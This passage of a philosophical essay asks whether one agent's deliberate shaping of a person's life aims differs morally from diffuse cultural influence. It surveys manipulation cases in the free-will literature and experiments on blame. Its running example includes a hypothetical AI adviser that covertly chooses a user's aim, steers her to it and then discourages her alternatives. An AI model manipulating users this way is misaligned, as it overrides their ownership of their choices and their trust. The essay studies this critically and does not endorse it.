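# Diffuse cultural influence and deliberate shaping by a single agent: is there a moral difference?

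## Two ways a person can come by her aims

People get most of their aims from other people. Parents, teachers, friends, employers, churches and films all influence what someone comes to care about, and few would say that they control her. Yet many people would object if a single agent chose an aim for her and led her to adopt it. Philosophers have discussed this apparent inconsistency in debates about upbringing, advertising, manipulation and free will, and it matters in practice now that people ask AI systems how to live. Philosophers disagree about whether the influence of a whole culture differs morally from deliberate shaping by a single agent and, if so, which feature makes the difference.

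An *aim* here is a goal or project, such as bringing up a child, that a person treats as worth organising part of her life around. This excludes wants like wanting lunch. *Diffuse influence* is the combined effect on a person's aims of many sources, none of which plans the result. A *designing agent* chooses an aim for another person and acts so that she comes to hold it. The agent can be a parent, a recruiter or a machine, and may or may not mean well.

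Mara sold a business at fifty, no longer needs paid work, and asks what to devote the rest of her life to. In one version of her story, several influences pull her in different directions. Her mother gives most evenings to the parish, and Mara admires her for it. A biology teacher once talked about tidal mud with an enthusiasm she still remembers. Films have given her the idea that free people travel, and half her friends simply enjoy their money. After two undecided years, she starts restoring the salt marsh outside her home town. In the other version, she asks an AI adviser, which decides that restoring the marsh is the right aim for her and leads her to adopt it over some months of conversation. In both versions she does the same work and loves it equally.

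People do ask machines such questions, though most are presumably deciding about a particular job rather than their life's work. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations with the company's chatbot from some 639,000 users. In roughly 38,000 of those conversations, about 6%, the user asked what she herself should do, and 26% of those requests concerned work and career. Some 22% of the people asking for guidance mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The others may have done so without mentioning it. Transcripts cannot show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind, so the success of Mara's adviser remains an assumption of the story.

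Her adviser influences what she wants, without stopping her from getting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives both equal weight. On this account, AI can help people set goals by bringing up options they would have missed, but it can also hinder them when long use leads them to defer to it excessively.

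### The exchange

The argument about Mara's adviser has three steps.

1. *The objection.* The adviser chose an aim for Mara and led her to it. It thereby took over a choice that belonged to her, and the aim she now serves is the adviser's.
2. *The answer.* Mara's aims would have come from other people anyway. If an outside origin stops an aim from being her own, then none of her aims is her own. If it does not, the marsh can be as much hers in the second version as in the first.
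3. *The reply.* Culture is a different kind of influence. It is impersonal, it comes from many places, and it conflicts with itself. The adviser is one agent, and it chose on purpose.

The answer in step 2 has good support as far as it goes. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett points out that carers and educators shape children intentionally, so an account of freedom that condemns a manipulator risks condemning every parent and schoolteacher too. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett accepts that we all remain to some degree subject to the wills of those who raised us. The alternative would be a person who creates herself by a spontaneous act, which Garnett thinks is probably incoherent. *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* rejects the attempt to find a person's real desires in innate or presocial tendencies. It proposes that a desire is someone's own if she can exercise first-person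 authority over it (roughly, if she can speak for it and make up her own mind about it), and desires she acquired through other people's teaching can pass that test.

*AI as IA* (2025), a discussion of AI as an aid to human thinking, gives a version of this answer for machines. It concedes that someone who always deferred to an AI adviser on weighty moral choices, and could only repeat its rationale, would arguably have failed to develop an important part of herself, but it concludes that considerations of autonomy seem to be the same for human and AI advisers. Step 3, however, compares an adviser with a culture, not with another adviser.

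Step 2 also proves less than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Jones travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. Likewise, "she would have got her aims from somewhere" is an incomplete defence of any particular influence on Mara. The example does not by itself settle what is wrong with the adviser's conduct, since Jones harms the rival, whereas Mara may be delighted with her marsh.

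Step 3 is the main difficulty, because a person who gives that reply asserts several differences at once. The first is intention, or whether somebody wants Mara to have this aim. The second is *tracking*, or whether an agent continues to follow whether she is developing as intended and is ready and able to correct her if she is not. The third is *concentration of influence*, the degree to which one source supplies a large share of what forms her aims. The fourth, which is distinct from concentration, is the absence of *competing sources*, influences that pull in another direction and that the first source does not control. The economist Friedrich Hayek relied on competition of this kind when he denied that any particular producer could determine what consumers want. The fifth is *accountability*, an identifiable party's duty to explain its influence, accept correction and give redress.

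These features can occur separately. A father who wants his daughter to become a doctor, but dies when she is ten, had the intention but never got the chance to correct her. A valley with one television station has concentrated influence even if the station's owners don't intend to shape anyone who lives there. Accountability may even favour the adviser, since Mara can write to the company responsible for it but has nobody to write to about the films that made her restless.

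### Four versions of the case

The two stories about Mara differ in how many sources shaped her aims and in whether anyone intended to shape them. Separating these two features requires four versions of the story, one for each combination.

| | Nobody has an intention about Mara's aims | Someone has an intention about Mara's aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Many sources** | Drift | Recruitment |
| **One source** | Tilt | Design |

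In the first story, *Drift*, Mara picks things up from the mother, the teacher, the filmmakers and the friends as they go about their own lives.

*Recruitment* keeps the crowd and gives its members plans. Her mother wants her to take over the parish hall, a friend wants her as a partner in a charity, and the old biology teacher, who now chairs a conservation trust, has decided that Mara should restore the marsh. Each works on her separately. The teacher wins. (Had they all agreed on the marsh beforehand, Mara would have heard many voices with one plan behind them, and the case would sit closer to Design.)

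*Design* is the adviser that selects the marsh and leads her to it.

*Tilt* also has a single adviser, with which Mara has much the same conversations. This adviser has no goal concerning what she ends up wanting and answers each of her questions as it comes. But its training gave it a leaning towards outdoor, restorative projects, perhaps because the people who rated its answers happened to like them. No engineer chose this leaning or knows about it. Over months of conversation, it is enough to lead Mara to the marsh.

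Tilt is the least familiar of the four and probably the closest to present technology. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about using chatbots for emotional support, observes that reflection with a chatbot can feel internally driven and free of social pressure, while training data, dominant narratives and cues in the conversation shape what the chatbot offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a related case, in which an algorithm tries variations of a platform's interface and keeps whatever raises the behaviour the platform's owners want. The algorithm may end up using influences that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Unlike those owners, nobody in Tilt has a target for Mara.

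The intention in the table is specifically *about Mara's aims*. The company behind the tilted adviser has many intentions that are not, such as selling subscriptions. A will can govern much of a person's life without being directed at her. In Garnett's example, a husband flies into violent rages when his desires go unmet, and his wife arranges her life around those desires, though he hardly thinks about her.

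In all four versions, Mara ends with the same aim, and nobody checks on her once she has taken it up. Nobody lies to her or hypnotises her. This excludes *bypassing*, which means changing someone's values without engaging her capacity to assess, accept or reject them. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes some views on which bypassing is part of what separates ordinary people from the victims in philosophers' manipulation cases, where an outsider implants someone's values. If bypassing occurred in Design but not in Drift, it could explain a difference in verdict that had nothing to do with intention or the number of agents.

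The original exchange compares Drift with Design, which differ in both intention and concentration, so a reader who excuses Drift and condemns Design does not yet know why. If she finds Tilt as bad as Design, her objection cannot rest on intention alone. If she finds it as harmless as Drift, concentration alone is not enough to condemn an adviser. Recruitment similarly tests whether intention matters when the influence comes from a crowd. If only Design looks bad, that would suggest the features matter in combination, since a plan for Mara's life may be tolerable while other people are free to argue against it. The table leaves out correction and accountability, but one can add either to any version. For instance, the teacher could ring every month to check whether Mara is still enthusiastic.

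### Three questions about Mara

"Is there anything wrong here?" could mean three different things when asked about the four versions. Suppose that Mara, impatient to let the tide in, breaches a neighbour's sea wall without asking and floods his field. The question of responsibility is whether she is morally responsible for the flood, so that the neighbour may fairly blame her. The question of ownership is whether the aim she was serving is her own. The question of wronging is whether whoever shaped that aim wronged her. Writers on the subject often move from one question to another without saying so, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

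A person can be responsible for acting on an aim that is not truly her own. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, observes that many theories of autonomy, or self-government, count far fewer actions as autonomous than people ordinarily blame one another for. The philosopher David Velleman describes someone who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference and ends up in a shouting match that finishes the friendship. Looking back, she feels that her words came from resentment rather than from her. Velleman denies that the outburst was fully autonomous, yet most people would still blame her for being rude. He explains that she is to blame for having failed to keep watch over her resentment. Arpaly doubts that this works in general, because such an outburst sometimes deserves praise, as when the friend had become a scoundrel and the break was overdue,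 and a failure of vigilance cannot explain praise. So Mara might be to blame for the flood even if the marsh was never truly her own aim.

The inference also fails in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that a person may govern herself but be unable to tell right from wrong. Such a person could apparently do wrong without being to blame.

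Theories disagree about what makes an aim a person's own, and on several of them it makes no difference whether the aim came from culture or from an adviser. According to the strict coherentist views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, a person governs herself when her motives fit with what she endorses, however she came to endorse it. The verdict is then the same for all four Maras. It is also the same for incompatibilists, who hold that no one governs herself if causes outside her control determine her motives; a mother's example would then undermine self-government as much as an adviser's plan. A third group of theories makes ownership depend on whether Mara can question the aim and would give it up if she found good reason to. Any of the four influences could leave her able or unable to do this. Garnett defines autonomy as resistance to subjection to other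 people's wills, and on this view it does matter whether somebody's will lies behind Mara's aim concerning the marsh.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies a notion of ownership to real conversations with an AI assistant by asking whether a person's value judgments are true to her own values. In its example, someone who thinks a forest matters discusses a plan to clear it and, under pressure she doesn't notice, puts economic needs first. Neither deference nor a change in behaviour counts as a loss by itself. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied showed severe potential for this or related distortions. The study measured potential because a transcript seldom reveals the user's values. This test is hard to apply to Mara. At fifty she has principles, but they may not decide between a marsh and a parish hall, and if they don't, the adviser's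 suggestion can hardly conflict with them.

Whether a person has been wronged is a further question. Garnett treats freedom from other people's wills as one ingredient of a good life, and says that lacking it does not directly amount to having been wronged. Young children lack it, and parents are justified in directing them for their own good. Conversely, an act can wrong someone and leave her more self-governing than before. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because Irving manipulates her into it. Irving may have done the right thing on balance, but helping her without manipulation would have been better, which suggests that something counted against the method even though it served her own decision. Defenders of autonomy-based accounts can answer that Irving undermined her autonomy briefly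 but strengthened it overall. The philosopher Sophie Gibert, whose view the same entry reports, thinks that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right of the victim's.

Mara's responsibility for the flood does not clear whoever shaped her. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that one agent can be fully blameworthy for what another freely and intentionally does, just by intentionally creating the conditions for the act in a way that causes it. More than one person can be fully blameworthy for the same act, so the neighbour could have both Mara and whoever shaped her to blame. But Blomberg's condition requires an intention, and in Drift and Tilt nobody intended Mara to have the aim, let alone to breach the wall.

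## Whether an intention behind the influence makes it worse

The adviser in Design wants Mara to take up the marsh, whereas nobody in Tilt wants that. To test whether the intention matters in itself, we would have to remove it and keep everything else about the influence the same. The philosopher Alfred Mele devised cases that come close to doing this, and much of the later debate is about them. The cases concern moral responsibility, usually for a murder, and involve methods far more drastic than conversation, so applying them to Mara takes some care.

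### Sally, Natalie, Ernie and Bernie

When Sally goes to bed, she is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing. She keeps her memories, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck, by contrast, was not wholehearted about his cruelty when he was younger, and he freely set out to become so.

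*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, by the philosophers Gabriel De Marco and Taylor Cyr, predicts that many readers will hold Chuck responsible for his killings but not Sally for hers. Both act on the same values and may reason about them equally well, so the difference in responsibility would have to lie in how they got those values.

Natalie was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house one night and changed her in much the same way the psychologists changed Sally. Like Sally, she wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour, but no agent caused the change in her. Anyone who excuses both women therefore needs a reason other than the psychologists' intention.

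In the second pair of cases, the goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and she knows both. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote that will grow into Ernie, who will bring it about. Bernie is exactly like Ernie and does the same thing, but his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Nobody erased Ernie's values, since he had none when Diana made the zygote. So anyone who thinks Ernie is less responsible than Bernie has to base that on Diana's involvement, since Ernie's mind wasn't damaged.

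Two kinds of theory address these cases. On *bypassing views*, Sally is not responsible because the psychologists bypassed her judgment, which a storm can also do. On *manipulator-focused views*, she is not responsible, or is less responsible, because her actions result from another agent's will.

| | Sally (psychologists) | Natalie (storm) | Ernie (goddess) | Bernie (nobody) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
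| **Bypassing views** | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| **Manipulator-focused views** | Less or not responsible | Responsible | Less or not responsible | Responsible |

Each family has one verdict that many people find hard to accept. Defenders of manipulator-focused views are often happy to call Natalie responsible, and some compatibilists (who think that people can be responsible in a deterministic universe), including John Martin Fischer, are happy to say the same of Ernie. In *The Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011), Fischer imagines that a couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the usual way but with specific intentions about what he will do. Fischer thinks those intentions are irrelevant to Ernie's responsibility decades later. According to Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds people responsible when someone designed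 them at the start of life but excuses them when the manipulation is direct and immediate.

Bypassing excuses less than one might expect. Plenty of everyday influences probably change people's attitudes without engaging their judgment, and it would be absurd to excuse everyone on that account. Mele's own condition is accordingly demanding. As De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets it out, a person is not directly responsible for an act if four things are true. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing. She was responsible for having those values. Recent bypassing, to which she did not consent, then suddenly and radically transformed them. And the transformation left her unable to act otherwise, or able to only because of other values that came with it. (The inability need not be a physical one. It may be of the kind Martin Luther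 reportedly claimed when he said that he could do no other.)

None of this happens to Mara in any of the four versions. She was undecided beforehand, no one bypassed her judgment, and she changed over months. On a bypassing view, she is therefore as responsible for restoring the marsh in Design as in Drift. A reader who feels that the adviser's plan makes her less responsible needs a manipulator-focused view, so it matters whether anyone can state one that works.

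### Waller's conditions and Herdova's marks

The philosopher Robyn Waller has proposed one of the clearest. A person deserves less blame or praise for doing something than she otherwise would if

1. another agent effectively intends that she do it;
2. that agent brings it about by intervening; and
3. she did not intentionally get the agent to intend it.

An *effective intention*, here, is an intention that another person do or want something, which brings that about and which the person did not arrange herself. Requiring the intention to bring about the result excludes a case familiar from Harry Frankfurt's work, in which a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain, ready to force a certain choice on him, but never has to because the man makes it unprompted. Most philosophers think the man is responsible for his choice. The last condition would exclude the friend's influence if Mara had told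 a friend to nag her into the marsh project whenever her nerve failed, since she could hardly cite the nagging as an excuse afterwards.

Diana meets all three conditions with respect to Ernie. Mara's adviser in Design seems to meet them too, because Mara asked it what to do with her life but did not ask it to want the marsh for her. The biology teacher in Recruitment also meets them. Waller's conditions therefore divide Mara's four stories by whether someone intended the result, regardless of how many other people were talking to her.

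The three conditions also apply to trivial cases. Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. A friend remarks that he has been cranky lately and suggests a Snickers, and he eats one. The friend intended this and brought it about, so the conditions imply that Carl deserves less blame than if he had thought of it himself. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to find that implausible. Waller can answer that the reduction may be tiny. But many people think that Ernie's responsibility shrinks a great deal, perhaps to nothing, and since he and Carl satisfy the same conditions, something else must explain the gap. Waller suggests that it is the scope of the intention, since Diana's dictates everything Ernie does and the friend's covers one chocolate bar. De Marco and Cyr reply that Diana might care about a single act and be indifferent to the rest of Ernie's life. Waller's suggestion also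 poses a difficulty for anyone who rests the case against Mara's adviser on intention. If the gap between Ernie and Carl comes from how much of a life one agent settles, it is explained mostly by something closer to concentration of influence.

De Marco and Cyr's other objection uses cases in which the psychologists' plan goes wrong. In one, the new Sally notices that a second neighbour, Henry, has seen her disposing of George's body, so she kills Henry too, which the psychologists neither planned nor foresaw. In another, they make a small mistake in altering her, and she kills Henry instead of George. In a third, they go to the wrong address and alter Sally instead of a woman called Hallie. Anyone who excused Sally for killing George will probably excuse her in all of these cases. Yet nobody effectively intended these killings, so she has no excuse under Waller's conditions.

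One could loosen the conditions so that Sally's responsibility shrinks in proportion to how well her act fits the psychologists' plan. Killing Henry fits a plan to kill George fairly well. But suppose the psychologists had been trying to produce someone who bakes pies for her neighbours, and through incompetence produced a murderer. Her act would not fit their plan at all, yet she seems no more responsible than before.

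Mara's flood has the same structure. Her adviser wanted her to restore a marsh and never considered that she might breach the neighbour's sea wall. By Waller's conditions, she deserves less praise for the marsh but full blame for the flood, although both resulted from the same months of conversation. Some readers will accept that because Mara still had her own judgment when she started digging. Sally's judgment was no longer her own in that way, which suggests that the implanted values matter more in her case than anyone's intentions.

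Marcela Herdova examines the idea that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists six typical marks of being someone else's tool, without insisting that any one of them is necessary. The more of these marks a person has, the more of a tool she may be, and with enough of them she loses some or all of her freedom or responsibility.

- The manipulator deliberately ensures that she acts in certain ways, covertly and without her consent, and does so by more than omission.
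- The manipulator has a vested interest in her acting in those ways.
- She would not have acted like this, or had the psychology she has, if the manipulator had not deliberately brought it about.
- If the manipulator had wanted her to do something else, she would have done that.
- The manipulator bypasses her reasoning, or arranges things so that it can recommend only one course, or gives her exactly the powers of reasoning that suit the purpose.
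- The influence is not reciprocal.

This works better for Carl's friend, who makes an open suggestion and ensures nothing. It works less well if a manipulator induces Carl's urge by flashing subliminal messages about snacks. Carl can always resist and gives in only about one time in twenty, yet by De Marco and Cyr's count, every mark except the third applies to his snacking. Far fewer apply to Sally when she kills the wrong neighbour, since the psychologists did not ensure that killing and had no interest in it. Carl could therefore count as more of a tool than Sally.

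Mara's adviser has some of the marks, depending on the details of the story. If it hides from her that it has settled on the marsh, it acts covertly. If it could as easily have led her to the parish hall, the fourth mark applies too. It doesn't bypass her reasoning, though it might choose what to mention so carefully that only one answer looks sensible. An adviser that told her at the start which aim it favoured, and why, would have the same intention but fewer of the marks. Herdova's list thus gives a reason to care about secrecy and control as well as intention, which can exist without either.

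Luck is also a problem for views that focus on the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe a novice neurosurgeon who tries to turn a gentle woman, Nelida, into a killer and succeeds by chance. Most of his later patients die in surgery. Nelida seems as excusable as Sally, but a surgeon with so little skill hardly ensured the result. Waller's conditions cover her if an intention that succeeds by luck can count as effective. Other manipulator-focused views rely more on control. Gideon Yaffe's is based on tracking. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's is based on whether the manipulator's decision is the most reliable cause of the act, and the novice's decision was not a reliable cause.

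De Marco and Cyr think the cases favouring bypassing views are more varied than philosophers had supposed, since many of them include a manipulator who lacks only the right intention or enough skill. They do not conclude that manipulator-focused views must fail. Every existing view has some implication that people find counterintuitive, and Ernie's case remains a problem for bypassing views.

### A machine with nobody behind it

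Derk Pereboom argues that no one is responsible in a deterministic universe, using four cases about a Professor Plum. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) summarises them. In the first case, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill a man called White. In the second, they programme him in advance to behave as they intend. In the third, he grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the fourth.

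On this argument, being shaped by a society excuses Plum exactly as much as being shaped by a team of designers. Defenders of Mara's adviser similarly point out that her aims would have come from other people anyway, but they conclude that the adviser is harmless, while Pereboom concludes that nobody is responsible. Michael McKenna has shown that the argument also works in reverse. An open-minded inquirer should start out undecided about whether the ordinary man is responsible, and if the cases really do not differ, she should still be undecided about the man manipulated by neuroscientists.

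Someone who holds a manipulator-focused view will object that Plum is excused only because of the neuroscientists. Pereboom responds by replacing them with a machine. De Marco quotes a version of the case by the philosopher Xiaofei Liu, in which Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. No agent designed the machine or controls it. The signals give Plum his character, his values and his habits of reasoning, he thinks much as an ordinary person does, and he kills White. If Plum still doesn't seem responsible, a manipulator can't be the explanation.

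Liu accepts the case but rejects the verdict that Plum is not responsible. Random signals are causes that nobody chose, and so are most of the causes that make ordinary people what they are. Liu argues that if ordinary people in a deterministic world are responsible, then so is Plum, and the case does not undermine manipulator-focused views. Liu also presents a dilemma for defenders of bypassing views. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. Otherwise, they must accept that he is responsible even though he seems not to be, which philosophers call taking a hard line.

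De Marco answers that the case is underdescribed. Plum is reasoning, and in reasoning one thought helps to cause another, so the signals can't be the only causes of his thoughts. Whether he is responsible therefore depends on what the signals add. If they first reach him as an adult whose values ruled out killing, and they suddenly overturn those values, Mele's condition excuses him. It doesn't excuse everyone else, because most people never go through such a change.

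This seems right about the sudden version, which is the same as Natalie's storm except for the equipment. Liu's argument is stronger when the signals are one steady influence among many from childhood onwards, because it is then hard to say how Plum differs from anyone else. Tilt is more like this gradual version. The unnoticed leaning in Mara's adviser is one of many influences on her that nobody chose, and if Liu is right about Plum, Mara is fully responsible for what she does under it. That leaves open whether she would be less responsible if the adviser had intended to influence her.

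Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, gives a different reason to think that an agent's involvement matters. On this account, directly manipulating Plum changes the kind of causal process involved, so that he no longer exercises intentional agency at all. If so, his case differs from ordinary determinism even though the same thoughts pass through his head. However, the argument is about direct manipulation, so it applies poorly to an adviser who gives Mara reasons and leaves her to act on them.

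### Experiments on intention and blame

The philosophers' cases rely on predictions about how most people will judge them, and psychologists have collected some of those judgments. For the first study in *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw recruited 78 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants read about a government whose country runs short of food. In one version, the government destroys farm machinery and food stores on purpose, hoping that hungry industrial workers will attack a village and start a war. In the other, it destroys them by mistake. In both, the workers hear that the village has food, raid it and kill innocent people, without knowing what the government intended.

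Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, even though the workers knew nothing of the government's intention. Average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 in the planned version and 5.32 in the accidental version, a gap of 0.62 standard deviations. Blame for the government changed more, rising from 5.05 in the accidental version to 6.27 in the planned one, a gap of 1.12 standard deviations.

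The second study, with 334 people, is close to a test of De Marco and Cyr's botched plans. The government had the same plot in both versions, but the workers raided either the village it intended or one on the far side of the country. Blame for the workers was 3.89 when they raided the intended village and 4.27 when they raided the wrong one. Given Waller's conditions, one would expect a difference in this direction, but it is only 0.22 standard deviations, and blame for the government hardly changed.

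Phillips and Shaw then looked for the reason. Across four scenarios and 405 participants, the planned versions lowered blame for the person who did the deed by about 0.7 of a point. The judgment that the planner had *made* that person do it statistically accounted for much of this reduction. Judgments of how wrongly the planner had acted did not, which counts against the idea that blame is a fixed quantity and that some of it had shifted to the planner. In a further study of 300 people, about half rated how far the situation had caused the deed, and their ratings were no higher when someone had created the situation on purpose. Participants seem to have seen the person who did the deed as controlled from a distance. Statistical analyses of this kind are weak evidence about which judgment came first, and when Phillips and Shaw tested the reverse order in an earlier study, the result narrowly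 missed significance.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the features of manipulation separately. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people after exclusions. Each participant read one version of one of six stories. In a typical story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he overturns the table onto a man, who dies. In the contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman does the same thing because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Murray and Lombrozo averaged ratings of moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation on a scale from 1 to 7. When the second character (here, the businessman) was a person who meant to kill, the average was 3.52 after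 full manipulation and 5.74 without it.

De Marco and Cyr object that these two stories differ in more than the tourist's intention. The pill gives a presumably normal man a murderous desire, while the nut merely startles a man who was already prepared to kill. The size of the change could explain the result just as well. They also note that the differences in Phillips and Shaw's work are small and that nobody in those stories undergoes a reversal like Sally's. These objections are fair, and they mean that the pill and the nut can't serve as evidence about intention alone.

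It has less force against Murray and Lombrozo's later experiments, which add one feature at a time. The businessman's ratings did not detectably change when a person replaced the pigeon, when the tourist dropped the nut on purpose without foreseeing any effect, or when he foresaw that the businessman would jump up. They first changed when the tourist intended the jump, averaging 4.53 when he wanted to fluster the businessman and 4.93 when he merely foresaw the jump. The effect was small, with the tourist's intention accounting for about 2% of the variation that the other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = .02). When the tourist also intended Cedric's death, the ratings fell only if the businessman intended it too, from 5.44 to 4.87.

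Bypassing had a much larger effect. In the last experiment, the tourist meant to have Cedric killed in every version, but he used a drug in some and the hot coffee in others. The average was 4.49 with the coffee and 3.43 with the drug (partial eta squared = .13). Among people who intended the killing, only those whose minds the manipulator had bypassed scored below the midpoint of the scale.

Even the small effect of intention may have little to do with manipulation. In several of Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, the tourist's ratings also fell when the businessman intended the death. The businessman acts second and can't have influenced the tourist, so participants may partly have been responding to the fact that both people had plans. The first person's conduct affected the second person's ratings more than the second's affected the first's only when bypassing was involved.

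One result is closer to Sally and Natalie, and it favours the manipulator-focused side. Adam Feltz, whose work Murray and Lombrozo describe, compared manipulation by an agent with "manipulation" by a brain tumour, and found that the tumour lowered people's judgments of responsibility significantly less. An agent's involvement seems to lower those judgments further, even though both cases involve bypassing.

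Unlike its tilted counterpart, Mara's adviser foresees and intends her choice, but neither adviser bypasses her judgment. The closest of these experiments suggests that most people would hold her slightly less responsible in Design, but still clearly responsible. This extrapolates from short stories about strangers who kill, in which nobody spends months talking something through.

### From responsibility to ownership and wronging

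Much of this depends on the question being asked, as a case about someone's aims shows. In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr (2019) describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor wants her to give everything to her studies and can't persuade her, so he has neuroscientists secretly alter her to care more about school and less about the rest. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, and after weighing the reasons, she stays home.

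Whether Beth's new devotion is her own seems a more important question than whether she is responsible for missing the trip. Mele's theory allows for different answers to the two questions. De Marco points out that Mele's earlier account concerns what it takes to possess a value autonomously, and that a person who was compelled to have a value does not possess it autonomously. Being compelled to have a value is different from being compelled to act on it, so Beth might be responsible for an evening's study even if the devotion that led to it was not truly her own.

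Fischer has suggested that people respond to a loss of autonomy in manipulation cases, and he thinks responsibility does not require autonomy. If he is right, the philosophers' cases are better evidence about whether a person's values are her own than about responsibility, which they were meant to test. This does not obviously strengthen the case that intention matters. If a storm had given Beth her new zeal, the zeal would have been just as foreign to the life she had built, and on Mele's account it would be no more her own. On Garnett's account, however, the professor takes something from her that the storm would not, because only he subjects her to his will. The disagreement about Natalie therefore arises again over whether Beth's values are her own. The experiments can't settle it because participants rated only blame, free will and causation.

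Wronging is different, since a storm can't wrong anybody. Intention also affects how people judge the one who exerts the influence much more than how they judge the one influenced. In the experiment where the tourist either intended or merely foresaw the businessman's jump, intention had a partial eta squared of .13 for ratings of the tourist and .02 for ratings of the businessman. The philosopher Patrick Todd points out that a manipulator also seems to have no standing to blame the person he manipulated, and takes this as a sign that the person is not blameworthy. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* looks for another explanation, and an everyday case suggests one. If Mara's old teacher had talked her into breaching the wall, he could hardly reproach her for it, but her neighbour still could.

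The results about the tourist and the government do not carry over directly to Mara's adviser. Those manipulators intended either an attack or a trick that ended in a death, so it is no surprise that people think worse of them. An adviser that intends Mara to restore a salt marsh intends something good, and she may well be glad of it. If the adviser still wrongs her, the wrong must lie in how it changed her mind or in its having made the choice for her.

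## Correcting a person who strays from the intended aim

Suppose the adviser keeps steering Mara after she has taken up the marsh. It asks how the planting is going. When she mentions that a friend has invited her to Lisbon for the winter, it reminds her how flat she felt after her last long trip. What it tells her is true, and if she had become interested in the parish hall instead, it would have found something true to say against that. In the original four versions, nobody checked on Mara once she had her aim. Many readers will like this version less than Design, although the adviser's intention is the same.

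De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* sets out an explanation that Gideon Yaffe offered in 2003. Someone shuts a boy in a dark room from a very early age to make him too docile ever to help overthrow a certain monarch. A second boy, whom Yaffe calls Unlucky, goes through the same confinement and conditioning by misfortune. The two may grow up with identical characters. But if the first had started to become defiant, his captor would have acted to make him docile again, whereas Unlucky would have become defiant. In Yaffe's phrase, "fewer lives are available" to the first boy.

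The captor is tracking what Yaffe calls a pattern of response to reasons. *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination* (Raimondi, 2021) explains that this pattern consists partly of a person's beliefs about which facts are reasons for doing what, and partly of the feelings and desires that move her to act on those beliefs. In another of Yaffe's examples, a woman attends a weekend seminar run by the sect leader David Koresh and comes away believing that he is the messiah. When he later asks her for money, she thinks it over carefully and gives it. A second woman gives him money because her tea leaves tell her that he is trustworthy. The second woman may have lost faith in tea leaves by the next time he asks, but the first will find it harder to lose faith in Koresh, because he watches for doubts and deals with them.

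To track someone, a manipulator must be able, as well as willing, to correct her. Yaffe describes a monarch who is determined to prevent a prisoner's rescue but has too little control over his servants to do so, and who therefore doesn't undermine the prisoner's freedom. But tracking doesn't require an intention. Yaffe's example is a robotic tutor, which can track how a pupil responds to reasons even though it can't form intentions. A thermostat likewise brings a room back to nineteen degrees without intending to.

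Garnett thinks Yaffe is almost right. The captor has not taken any options away, because an option is something a person can choose, and people don't typically choose their values. But he has made it less likely that the boy would turn out differently, and Garnett holds that this subjects the boy further to the captor's will. The degree of subjection also depends on how strongly the boy would reject the captor's intention if he knew about it, and on how specific that intention is. For example, getting someone to stay in her room subjects her more than getting her to stay in the country.

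On this account, correction can be harmless if the person wants it. Garnett's example is a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit. If Mara had asked the adviser to keep her committed to the marsh through the winter, its remarks about Lisbon would have been help with her own plan. She didn't ask, and she might object if she knew it had a reply ready for every alternative.

### The source of an action

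Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have developed a related idea into a theory of causation. They start from the view that one thing causes another if intervening on the first, while leaving everything else in place, would change the second. Any action has many causes in this sense, and its *causal source* is the one most strongly connected to it. Strength has two measures, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*.

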